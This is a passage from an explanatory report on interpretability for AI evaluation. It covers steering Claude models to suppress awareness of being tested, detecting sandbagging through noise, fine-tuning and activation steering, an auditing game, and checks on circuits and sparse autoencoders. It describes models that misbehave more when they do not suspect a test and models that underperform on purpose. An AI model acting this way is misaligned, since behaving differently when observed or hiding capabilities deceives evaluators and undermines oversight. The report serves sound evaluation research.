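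The audits also did not establish why conversations with fewer mentions of tests tended to contain more bad behaviour. One internal representation may cause both the mentions and the restraint, or writing "this is a test" may itself make the model more careful. The o3 experiment that Apollo Research cites somewhat supports the second possibility, since inserting such sentences into o3's reasoning was enough to reduce its misbehaviour.

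### Does the direction matter when nobody is steering?

Steering along a direction can have a large effect on a model even if that direction plays little part in its normal behaviour. To check for this, Anthropic gave the earlier snapshot each of the 100 temptations ten times without steering and compared the 1,000 responses. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted which ones would be harmful only slightly better than chance. Measuring the features on the prompts alone showed the same pattern, but even more weakly.

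This is consistent with the steering results, but it suggests that these features account for only a small part of the variation. The researchers conclude that, on some tests, only part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends on recognising the test. The final version of Sonnet 4.5, when steered, never behaved worse in their experiments than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 did without steering.

If anything, that comparison puts Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage. The researchers expect other Claude models to be sensitive to test awareness too, so the older models might also have behaved worse if it had been suppressed.

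### Later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. Steering again made the model mention tests less often, but it had little effect on how often the model misbehaved. Tim Hua, a researcher who has run similar steering experiments, noted that a difference in training might explain this. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on temptations much like the ones in its tests. Hua guesses, without much confidence, that Opus 4.5's good behavior therefore depended less on recognizing a test. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether he is right. If he is, that would be a good reason not to train models on scenarios that resemble the tests.

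For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an early version of the model and a more uniform method. An automated system wrote matched prompts for three directions:

- whether an agent recognises that it is being tested;
- whether someone is monitoring or reviewing its outputs;
- whether an agent behaves differently when observed.

The researchers steered at every layer with a strength of 0.1, meaning 10% of the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This was about the strongest push that left the model's writing normal. It is large compared with a typical reading along a single direction, because an activation's length is spread over thousands of directions. If it were spread evenly over 10,000, a typical reading along each would be 1% of the length (1/√10,000), and a push of 10% would be ten times that.

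The researchers also matched the controls more closely to the directions under study by building them from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and another about a train leaving it. Unlike a random SAE feature, this kind of control tests whether any contrast between two similar sentences would have the same effect.

Suppressing each of the three directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more in the automated audits. The largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model, with smaller increases in obeying harmful system prompts and in deceiving users. The increase in deception came from small changes in the ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even with steering. Overall, the steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without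 steering.

Anthropic then ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three directions. The effect on deception and on leaving out important facts was slightly larger than in earlier models, though the company still described it as modest.

In the model internals section of the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic describes having a Claude model use an NLA to review transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In some, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model recognised a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. In others, the model seemed to think the environment was fake and was testing whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway.

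These readings suggest that test awareness won't always make a model behave better, though they come from an early snapshot of the model and can't show what it would have done without that recognition. A model that thinks nothing is real may see no harm in going along, and suppressing the awareness might then improve its behaviour. If a set of tests included some cases where awareness improved behaviour and others where it worsened it, the effects could cancel out, and an evaluator who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that test awareness didn't matter.

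### Suppressing caution by accident

Comparing against random directions can show that an effect is specific to the chosen direction, but not what that direction represents. A direction that represents both "this is a test" and "be careful" would pass this control, because suppressing it would make the model more harmful than random steering does, even if awareness of the test had no influence.

Anthropic thinks this possibility is unlikely but can't rule it out. Its pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the texts that activate the SAE features don't seem to be about ethics. This argument is reasonable for the pair about fictional and real scenarios. It is less convincing for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" as well as "fake". A model that is worse at noticing fraud might well falsify records more readily, whether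 or not it thinks the records are real. The fictional–real direction also increased bad behaviour in the audits, so the overall finding doesn't depend on this feature.

A better control would use directions for related concepts, such as danger, dishonesty or suspicion of other people. If suppressing "suspicion of other people" had the same effect as suppressing "this is a test", there would be little reason to attribute the result to test awareness.

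The problem is harder if caution and test awareness are the same thing. The steering results for Opus 4.6 were similar to those for Mythos Preview, with modest increases in misuse and in obeying harmful system prompts. Anthropic acknowledged that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than its tests suggest. But it suggested that wondering "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and that the model might do the same with real users. In that case, steering removes a defence the model would still have after release, so the steered results make it look more dangerous than it is.

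The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this shouldn't be very difficult to test. One way would be to measure how active the direction is during real misuse attempts by ordinary users. If it is as active there as in the tests, the model probably carries this defence into real use.

### Suppressing what the model says

The opposite error is also possible, because steering may stop the model from mentioning tests without stopping it from recognizing them. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that steering Opus 4.6 reduced its stated awareness of being tested but often reduced its unstated awareness much less. However, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues weakened the same model's recognition of tests, their NLA measure did fall, so the result may depend on how awareness is measured.

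Measuring this is harder than it sounds. A probe along *v* can't be used to check whether steering along *v* has worked. Its reading has to fall, because the evaluator has just subtracted that direction:

$$v \cdot h' = v \cdot h + a\,\lVert v \rVert^2$$

The reading would fall by this amount even if a second copy of the information remained elsewhere in the model. The evaluator therefore needs a measure that doesn't depend on the same direction, such as a probe trained on different examples and applied at a later layer.

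Hua thinks Anthropic should have steered Opus 4.5 at several layers instead of only the middle one, and brought its mentions of tests closer to zero. He would then have been somewhat more confident that the unstated awareness was gone too. This would make sense if stated and unstated awareness have the same cause. But steering could also reduce the mentions by making the model less willing to say anything controversial, or less aware of what influences its decisions. The model might then keep acting on its awareness while giving the evaluator even less sign of it. Stronger steering is also more likely to damage the model, so fewer mentions aren't always an improvement.

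### A state that never occurs in use

Even if suppression worked perfectly, the model could behave differently in the test than after release. The steered model still reads a prompt full of suspicious coincidences, such as an unlogged maintenance window just before a compliance scan, but is less able to recognize them as suspicious. After release, the model would normally be unsuspicious because nothing in its situation was odd, which is a different internal state. The invented example showed a simple form of this difference, where a fixed push took the readings well outside their normal range.

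Evaluators can check for the problem by comparing the steered activations with activations from real use. If the steered activations lie far outside the normal range, evaluators can use a smaller *a*, or set each token's reading to a value typical of real conversations instead of subtracting the same amount from every token. This still wouldn't guarantee that the rest of the activation looked normal.

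Researchers can also try the method on a model whose real-world behaviour is known in advance. Hua and his collaborators trained models to act one way in tests and another way in deployment, then steered them to show their deployment behaviour on prompts that would otherwise have triggered the test behaviour. This is encouraging because they could check that steering brought out the behaviour they had planted and not some other misbehaviour. But they had trained the models to make this distinction, so it may be easier to find and reverse than one that arises by accident.

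For an ordinary model, the most informative comparison is between the steered run and a more realistic version of the same scenario without steering. If the model misbehaves in both, the steering result is much more believable. If it misbehaves only under steering, the realistic version may still have looked like a test, or the steering may have caused the misbehavior. Anthropic acknowledges that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests probably wouldn't be enough, and that evaluators also need to see it act normally in fully realistic, high-stakes situations.

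## Bringing out capabilities a model does not show

Steering can reveal that a model behaves worse than its test results suggested. Its scores may also understate what it can do.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 200 expert biology questions correctly, or 30%. Leaving aside lucky guesses and leaked answers, this score is a lower bound on its ability, because the model may be able to answer some of the other 140 questions but not do so because of a poor prompt, a refusal or sandbagging. A better prompt that gets 70 correct answers raises the bound to 35%, but no number of failed prompts can show that the model is unable to answer more.

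Evaluators can sometimes get a higher score from a model by altering its weights or activations, a practice researchers call model tampering. The new score is a lower bound on what the altered model can do. It applies to the original model only if the alteration brought out an ability the original already had rather than adding a new one.

Sandbagging is hard to establish in an ordinary model because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, evaluators have to compare the model's performance with its actual ability, which they may not know. Researchers therefore mostly experiment on models they have instructed or trained to underperform unless a particular signal appears in the prompt.

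### Adding noise to the weights

The simplest alteration is to add a small random number to each weight, repeat the test, and try again with more noise. An ability usually depends on many weights working together, so noise should lower the score of a model that is not sandbagging. A habit of underperforming may be more fragile. If the noise disrupts that habit before it damages the ability, the score rises, which is a sign of sandbagging.

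Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried about 100 strengths of noise with five sets of random numbers each. They measured the effect with an improvement ratio:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{best score with noise}}{\text{score without noise}}$$

Adding noise to models told to underperform improved their scores in all 17 combinations of model and test. On school maths problems, for example, Llama 3 8B had an improvement ratio of 1.80 when told to do badly and 1.14 otherwise. A larger model, Mistral Large, underperformed without being told to. In a small test, two noisy versions of it solved all 30 problems, up from 66.6% without added noise, and their written reasoning no longer included arguments for failing.

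These early results were promising, but adding noise has since worked much less well on models trained to hide their capabilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that noise recovered only 0% to 3% of the missing score in eleven models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute and its partners got an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they weren't. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped too much to classify a single model this way.

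Noise can also raise the score of a model that isn't hiding any ability. The best score from 500 noisy versions will probably beat the original by luck, which may be why honest models' ratios were often slightly above 1. Noise might also stop a model from refusing too often or answering in the wrong format.

The ratio can mislead when the original score is very low. One model in Tice and colleagues' study had a ratio of 10.3 on multiple-choice science questions. A rise from 9% to 93% would produce that ratio, but so would a rise from 2.4% to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. A score of 2.4% is suspicious, since a model has to know the right answers to avoid them so reliably. But if noise only turns deliberate mistakes into guesses, it hasn't brought out that knowledge.

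### Fine-tuning on a few correct examples

In fine-tuning, the evaluator adjusts the model's weights to make correct answers more likely on some tasks, then tests it on other tasks of the same kind. A large jump in its score after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability, because a few examples can hardly teach a whole subject. But the examples may instead have taught it something smaller that raises the score, such as the expected format or a useful method.

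Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared fine-tuning with specially designed inputs as ways to recover knowledge a model was trained to forget. They used eight methods to try to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology, producing 65 versions of the model. These models weren't sandbagging, but as with sandbagging, evaluators need to know whether an ability is gone or only suppressed. The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge with five techniques that change only the input and six that change the activations or weights.

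The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input technique on 64 of the 65 versions. On 60 of the 65, it matched or beat an input technique from the UK AI Security Institute that was kept private from most of the team. The table shows accuracy on the biology test for the original model and for versions made with three of the forgetting methods.

| Version | Before any technique | Best input technique | Best tampering technique |
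|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |

Fine-tuning brought back most of the knowledge that rerouting seemed to have removed, within 16 small updates to the weights and using at most 128 examples. An evaluator who only varied the input would have concluded that nearly all of it was gone. A single update recovered more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One method resisted fine-tuning, but it had left the model barely able to write fluently.

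This is good evidence that the knowledge was still there, because a single update can teach a model little biology, but it isn't conclusive, since some of the training texts were biology papers. The same techniques raised the original model's score by only one point, but that model already knew the material, so a model that had never learned it would be a fairer comparison. All 65 versions also came from one fairly small model. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected tampering techniques, defences and scoring methods in one toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat such tests on other models.

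### Hidden ability or new learning?

Suppose the model that scored 30% on the 200 biology questions scores 31% with noise added and 70% after brief fine-tuning. The gain with noise is two more correct answers, which could easily be luck. Such a small gain is weak evidence against sandbagging, because adding noise has done poorly at revealing trained concealment.

After fine-tuning, the model gave 80 more correct answers, far too many to be luck. It may have been sandbagging before, deliberately withholding answers it could give. It may instead have had the ability all along but misunderstood the format. Or it may have learned something new from the fine-tuning examples.

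To separate new learning from hidden ability, the evaluator needs an honest comparison model that also starts at 30%. It should get the same examples, the same amount of training and the same choice of the best result. Here are two ways this could turn out:

| Model | Original | With noise | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 30% | 31% | 70% |
| Comparison model, if the examples teach a lot | 30% | 31% | 66% |
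| Comparison model, if they teach little | 30% | 31% | 36% |

If the comparison model reaches 66%, the examples are enough to explain nearly all of the rise. If it reaches only 36%, they explain about 6 of the 40 points, and hidden ability is the more likely explanation for the rest.

The comparison is less reliable the more the models differ. Honest models that score 30% may well be smaller than the model under test, and smaller models may learn less from the same examples. The evaluator can partly address this by using examples that show the format but contain none of the facts in the test. If the score still rises to 70%, the facts must already have been in the model, but this wouldn't show that the model had withheld them on purpose.

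### Altering activations

An evaluator can also steer the model away from underperforming without changing its weights. At first this seemed not to work. According to Le and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on models that hid their ability to answer multiple-choice questions or write code. Prompting sometimes brought out the hidden ability, but steering failed, and only fine-tuning brought out the ability to write code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

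Le and colleagues think the problem was the kind of steering. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation. They instead set the reading along a chosen direction to the value it has when the model is honest:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t\,v$$

Here *v* is a direction of length 1 that separates honest from sandbagging activations, and *t* is the average reading in honest runs. The formula replaces the current reading with *t*.

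In one small model, the reading was about −28 when the model was sandbagging and 68 when it was honest. As the researchers moved the reading from the sandbagging value towards the honest one, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, at a reading of roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Erasing the reading by setting it to zero moves it only 29% of the way, and recovered about a third of the missing score on average. Setting it to the honest value recovered 98% of it.

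Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the missing score, about the same as fine-tuning. Random directions recovered almost none of it. On the models from *The Elicitation Game* with hidden multiple-choice ability, the method recovered 94% and 99% in two cases and 44% in a third.

The result also depends on which layer the evaluator changes. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) argue that later layers can undo a change made too early, and that a change made too late comes after the model has already determined its answer. Changing a single well-chosen layer worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

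The main weakness is that the evaluator needs examples of the model being honest. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging activations can be enough, but the evaluator might not be able to get any from a model that really sandbags. Examples from a different kind of sandbagging are no substitute, since directions taken from models told to underperform recovered almost none of the hidden capability in models trained to underperform.

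*Activation Flow* (2026), by the same three researchers, reduced this problem with a method that needs only the correct answers to some of the questions. It calculates a single shift in the activations that makes the model favour the right answer to all of those questions. With 40 answers, average accuracy on new questions rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning and 92% for the honest models. The shift consists of a few thousand numbers, while fine-tuning adjusted about 10 million, so the shift has much less room for new facts and hidden ability is a more plausible explanation for the rise.

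The score could still rise for an innocent reason, such as the shift correcting a bad answer format or removing excessive caution. Evaluators should therefore try random directions and apply the same method to an honest model, whose score shouldn't rise much.

Evaluators should also read what the altered model writes. Le and colleagues tested their method on one of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had hardened against elicitation. The method seemed to recover 89% of the missing score when they looked only at the letter the model chose. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%. On a hardened model that Le and colleagues built themselves, the method recovered nothing and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although the model still had the ability.

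### The UK institute's auditing games

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew the model was sandbagging. Evaluators usually don't know whether a model is sandbagging, and they have to catch those that are without accusing honest ones. Taylor and colleagues tested both skills in an auditing game, in which investigators look for a planted behaviour without being told what it is.

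One team prepared five models, three honest and two, Cedar and Oak, that were sandbagging. It also gave some of the models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts, use deception probes, and compare the models with a weaker one it knew to be honest.

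The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. One of the honest models was the weaker comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, and they found it suspicious because they had expected it to be more capable.

They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. For each test they could prepare, they trained the model on a single correct example. Cedar improved so much that they identified it as sandbagging, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to train Oak on the one test where it was sandbagging. Training it afterwards raised its score by 35 percentage points, which would probably have revealed the sandbagging.

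| Method | Sandbagging models | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and prompts | Missed Cedar, raised suspicion of Oak | Flagged all three |
| Deception probes | High scores on Cedar, failed on Oak | False alarms, some caused by double negatives |
| Training on one correct example of the same test | Brought out the full ability of both | Some gains of 10 points or more |
| Training on a different test | Often worked on Cedar, failed on Oak | Could also raise scores |
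| Training not to refuse | No improvement | No improvement |

Further training was more useful than reading the internals. The probes were probably the best method in the first phase, because their scores were clearly higher on Cedar in many tests, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Their doubts were reasonable, since they could see the double negatives setting off the probes and had no clean way to correct for it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also warns that such probes vary between models and perform poorly on new types of deception.

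After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders. In the sandbagging models, they found active features for hedging and programming errors, which might have made investigators suspicious. But in the honest model from which both were made, the most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. Investigators could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

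Fine-tuning worked better for bringing out ability than for detecting concealment. The sandbagging model Oak gained 35 points from training, but only 13 when the researchers gave it the signal that made it stop sandbagging, so much of the gain from training may have been new learning. The honest comparison model also gained 10 points from training on one reasoning test. On noughts and crosses, training on one winning game raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. This was an extreme case of new learning, because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves.

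Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now on removing any sandbagging through training, whether or not they can show it was there. This makes sense when the aim is to learn how capable a model could be. But it doesn't tell a developer whether the model was trying to deceive anyone, which would matter a great deal in deciding how far to trust the model's other results.

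The game involved one team of investigators and two sandbagging models made from the same original, so we can't reliably estimate error rates from it. The models' hidden capabilities may have been easier to bring out than those of a model with its own reasons to underperform. Such a model might do well on tasks it recognises as training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Fine-tuning also requires correct examples, which may not exist for open-ended tasks such as research.

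### Predicting capabilities from internals

All these methods still need a test to measure the ability they bring out. A more ambitious aim is to predict a model's abilities from its internals before any test shows them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to try. Two systems with different internal pictures of the world can behave identically in every situation observed so far, yet make opposite decisions in a new one.

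So far researchers have made more modest predictions. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) used probes to predict a model's answer to a multiple-choice question before the model wrote out its reasoning, and did better than chance on all eight sets of questions. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to identify what kinds of capability a request called for before Llama 3.1 8B started its answer, and got all three labels right for 94% of 920 requests. But a model can represent what a task requires without being able to do the task.

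*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) comes closer to the aim. The researchers trained models on artificial tasks that several rules could solve, then used the models' attention patterns to predict which rule each would follow on unfamiliar inputs. This could work even when the model didn't carry out the rule directly through those patterns. Nobody knows whether such a simple method would work for a skill such as designing a cyberattack.

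The most direct attempt to forecast new capabilities uses models' outputs rather than their internals. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), judges compare transcripts from tests that have become too easy, and researchers use the comparisons to predict the abilities of models released about half a year later. The method underestimated how good the reasoning models of early 2025 would be at maths, and evaluators most need to foresee sudden jumps like that. In its research agenda, *Interpretability*, UK AISI says it hopes internal methods will detect latent capabilities. None of these studies has used a frontier model's internals to predict a dangerous capability that tests had not yet revealed.

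## Checking that an interpretation is correct

All of these methods depend on an interpretation, such as "this direction represents being tested" or "this feature represents deception". An interpretation can fit every example an evaluator has looked at and still be wrong.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with translation. A model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose it chooses the masculine, and researchers find a neuron that is active whenever it does. They might conclude that the neuron represents "doctor" and that the model bases gender on profession, which would be a bias. But if all the doctors in their examples are men, the neuron could just as well represent "male".

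Switching the neuron off wouldn't show which interpretation is correct, because the masculine form would become less likely under either one. The researchers need a case where the two interpretations lead to different predictions, such as a sentence about a male nurse. A "male" neuron should be active there, but a "doctor" neuron shouldn't.

### What to check

Many explanations of a model's behaviour take the form of a circuit, a set of the model's parts and the connections between them that supposedly carries out a task. Researchers check circuits and other explanations for several properties:

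| Property | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do the parts that the explanation treats as important really affect the behaviour that much? |
| Necessity | Does the behaviour suffer if we disable these parts? |
| Sufficiency | Can these parts produce the behaviour without the others? |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation account for? |
| Stability | Would we reach the same explanation with another random start or reworded prompts? |

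Researchers don't use these words consistently. Many call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient, for example.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest way to test whether part of a model is necessary for a task is ablation. The evaluator measures the model's performance on the task, then measures it again with that part's activation replaced by uninformative values. If performance drops, the part is apparently necessary.

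The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the part's activation. Setting the activation to zero is easy, but the part may never produce zeros in normal use, so a drop in performance could come from giving later layers an unusual input. Evaluators can instead use the part's average activation, or its activation on a different prompt. They should also ablate random parts of the same size to check that the effect is specific to the chosen part, just as steering experiments need random directions for comparison.

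Activation patching moves an activation from one run of the model to another. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". If we change the second "John" to "Mary", the answer becomes "John". We can score the model by subtracting its raw score for "John" from its raw score for "Mary". Patching then takes three runs, here with invented scores:

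1. Run the original sentence and save the activations. The score is 3.0.
2. Run the altered sentence. The score is −1.0.
3. Run the altered sentence again, but replace one part's activation with the saved one and let the later layers continue from there. The score is 2.0.

The share of the difference that the patch restores is:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{altered}}{\text{original} - \text{altered}} = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = 75\%$$

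This is good evidence that the part can influence the answer, but it doesn't prove that the part is responsible for 75% of the answer. Another part might also restore 75% on its own, since these shares don't have to add up to 100%.

Recovering the answer by restoring one part's original activation in the altered run also doesn't prove that the model needs that part. To test that, we patch in the other direction, putting the activation from the altered sentence into the original run. Suppose the score falls only from 3.0 to 2.6, which is 10% of the difference between the two runs. Another part probably carries the same information, so the model can manage without this one. The opposite can also happen. If two parts only work together, disabling either one ruins the answer, but restoring just one doesn't recover it.

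We also can't tell from the 75% what information the part carries. It could be the name "Mary" or "the answer is the first name in the sentence". To find out, we can take the part's activation from a sentence about Sarah and Tom whose answer is "Sarah", the first name, and patch it into the altered sentence about Mary and John. The model's answer should move towards "Sarah" if the part carries the name, and towards "Mary" if it carries the position.

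The choice of altered sentence also matters. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that replacing one of the names with a random one would change the task to choosing the right name over a random name. The percentage restored can also become meaningless when the original and altered scores are close. If the scores are 3.0 and 2.9, a patch that raises the altered score by 0.3 "restores" 300% of the difference.

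Testing a whole circuit also requires choosing which connections to keep. Each part sends its output to many later parts, and a circuit usually includes only some of these connections. The strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit, while a common, looser test keeps all of a part's outgoing connections if any of them is in the circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the looser test could raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

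### Two proposed standards

Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five dimensions, including *attribution faithfulness*, *completeness* and *stability*. To test attribution faithfulness, researchers alter each part and compare the effect with the importance the method assigned to that part. To test completeness, they measure how much of the behaviour, or of the activations, the explanation accounts for. To test stability, they repeat the analysis with different random starts, settings and wordings.

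The fourth dimension, *causal validity*, combines necessity and sufficiency with specificity, which is the target behaviour's share of all the effects researchers measure. If disabling a "deception" feature lowers a model's deception score by 6 points and its maths score by 6 points, the feature's specificity is 0.5. The last dimension, *human interpretability*, is whether an explanation helps people do a task better, such as predicting the model's answers to new questions.

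Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five, along with failures and comparisons with simple alternatives such as random directions and single neurons. This would make it harder to publish only the favorable results. They acknowledge that running every test may take too many resources for large studies and that any threshold for passing would be somewhat arbitrary.

Lee and colleagues set three conditions for an interpretation to count as evaluation. It must be falsifiable, meaning that some test result could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning that repeating the analysis finds the same mechanism. And it must be predictive, meaning that we can use it to predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tested.

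They judge that none of four common methods meets all three conditions. Probes and SAEs are both "maybe" falsifiable and "maybe" predictive, but only probes are reproducible. Concept bottleneck models, which are designed to reach their answers through concepts that experts have labelled, are falsifiable but not predictive. Maps of a model's attention fail all three conditions. These are judgements from a position paper, not measurements, but they come from people who want interpretability to succeed as a form of evaluation.

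They object mainly that altering a feature often changes several behaviours, works on some prompts but not on similar ones, and has much the same effect as altering a different feature. They also cite a refusal feature that researchers found using chat conversations, which failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

Prediction is the most useful of the three conditions for an evaluator, who has to make decisions about situations the tests didn't cover. It is sometimes possible. For example, Anthropic's researchers used their explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian to find faulty training examples.

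### Features that change between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn different features if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by pairing each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a pair as the same feature if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

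Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, both trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

Some of the features that didn't reappear were still interpretable. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. Its nearest counterpart in the other run was about letters inside longer, often non-English words. An auditor who trained only one SAE could therefore miss an interpretable feature by chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model actually uses. They also found that an older design, which penalises the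 features' total strength, was more stable than a newer one that keeps a fixed number of features active.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable features, which almost never reappeared, were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

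The unstable features also weren't just noise, because different SAEs placed them in roughly the same region of the activations. The SAEs divided that region along different directions, much as two people could map the same floor by measuring along the walls or along the diagonals.

This is a good reply to the worry that SAEs find nothing real, but it is less useful to an auditor. GPT-2 is small and old, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs and in the largest model they tested. A feature with little effect on average can also matter a great deal for safety. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns such as particular strings of letters, and a backdoor trigger could be such a string. Auditors could train several SAEs and pool their features. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable SAEs this way without worsening reconstruction.

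### What explanations leave out

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains only 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, though they don't cite a particular study for this range. The unexplained 20% to 40% may include the unusual cases an evaluator most wants to know about. Natural-language autoencoders leave a similar share of the variance in activations unexplained.

These percentages can also make an explanation look more complete than it is. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations by adding up features they had chosen, so they knew which features an SAE should find. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features, and some features were far more common than others, as in real models. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the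 variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones.

The fourth design, called TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while the other three still found almost none. So the choice of design can greatly affect how many features are recovered, and the reconstruction score doesn't show this. It's unclear whether real activations are easier or harder than these artificial ones, because nobody has a list of a real model's features to check against.

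### Finding structure in random networks

A good test of an interpretability method is to run it on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on ordinary versions of the models and on versions with random weights. A language model then described what each feature responded to, and they measured how well each description predicted which words activated the feature.

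In many cases, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones. A random network scrambles its input but can still produce a recognisable pattern for each word, so an SAE can find a feature for "lion" in a network that has learned nothing about lions. In line with this, the random models' features mostly responded to one word or a few. The trained models' features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, which suggests that they were more abstract. When the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh random noise every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

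Heap and colleagues conclude that an accurate description isn't enough to show that a feature reflects learning, and that researchers should routinely include random models for comparison. Their result doesn't show that SAE features in trained models are meaningless. They accept that some clearly come from what the model has learned, and the gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models.

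Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test in which the model was real but the SAE was partly random. They fixed some of the SAE's weights at their random starting values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting labelled concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
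| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The last two columns are closest on the test that involves altering the model, even though that test might seem the hardest to pass by accident. One version let each feature's direction move a limited distance from its starting point, so it could still learn something. But if an SAE that learned so little gets these scores, the same scores are weak evidence that an ordinary SAE has found the model's real features.

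### Several explanations for one behaviour

Researchers often speak of finding "the" circuit for a task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether there is only one by training a network so small that they could check every possible circuit. The network computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

One way to work this out is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and answer 1 if either is true. The two methods always give the same answer but involve different intermediate steps.

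Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within the network that did the task perfectly by themselves. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each as a series of logical steps, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also started from two methods and looked for where the network carries them out. Both methods fitted perfectly, with 159 ways of matching them to the network's neurons. These matches passed every patching test, so stricter patching would not have removed them.

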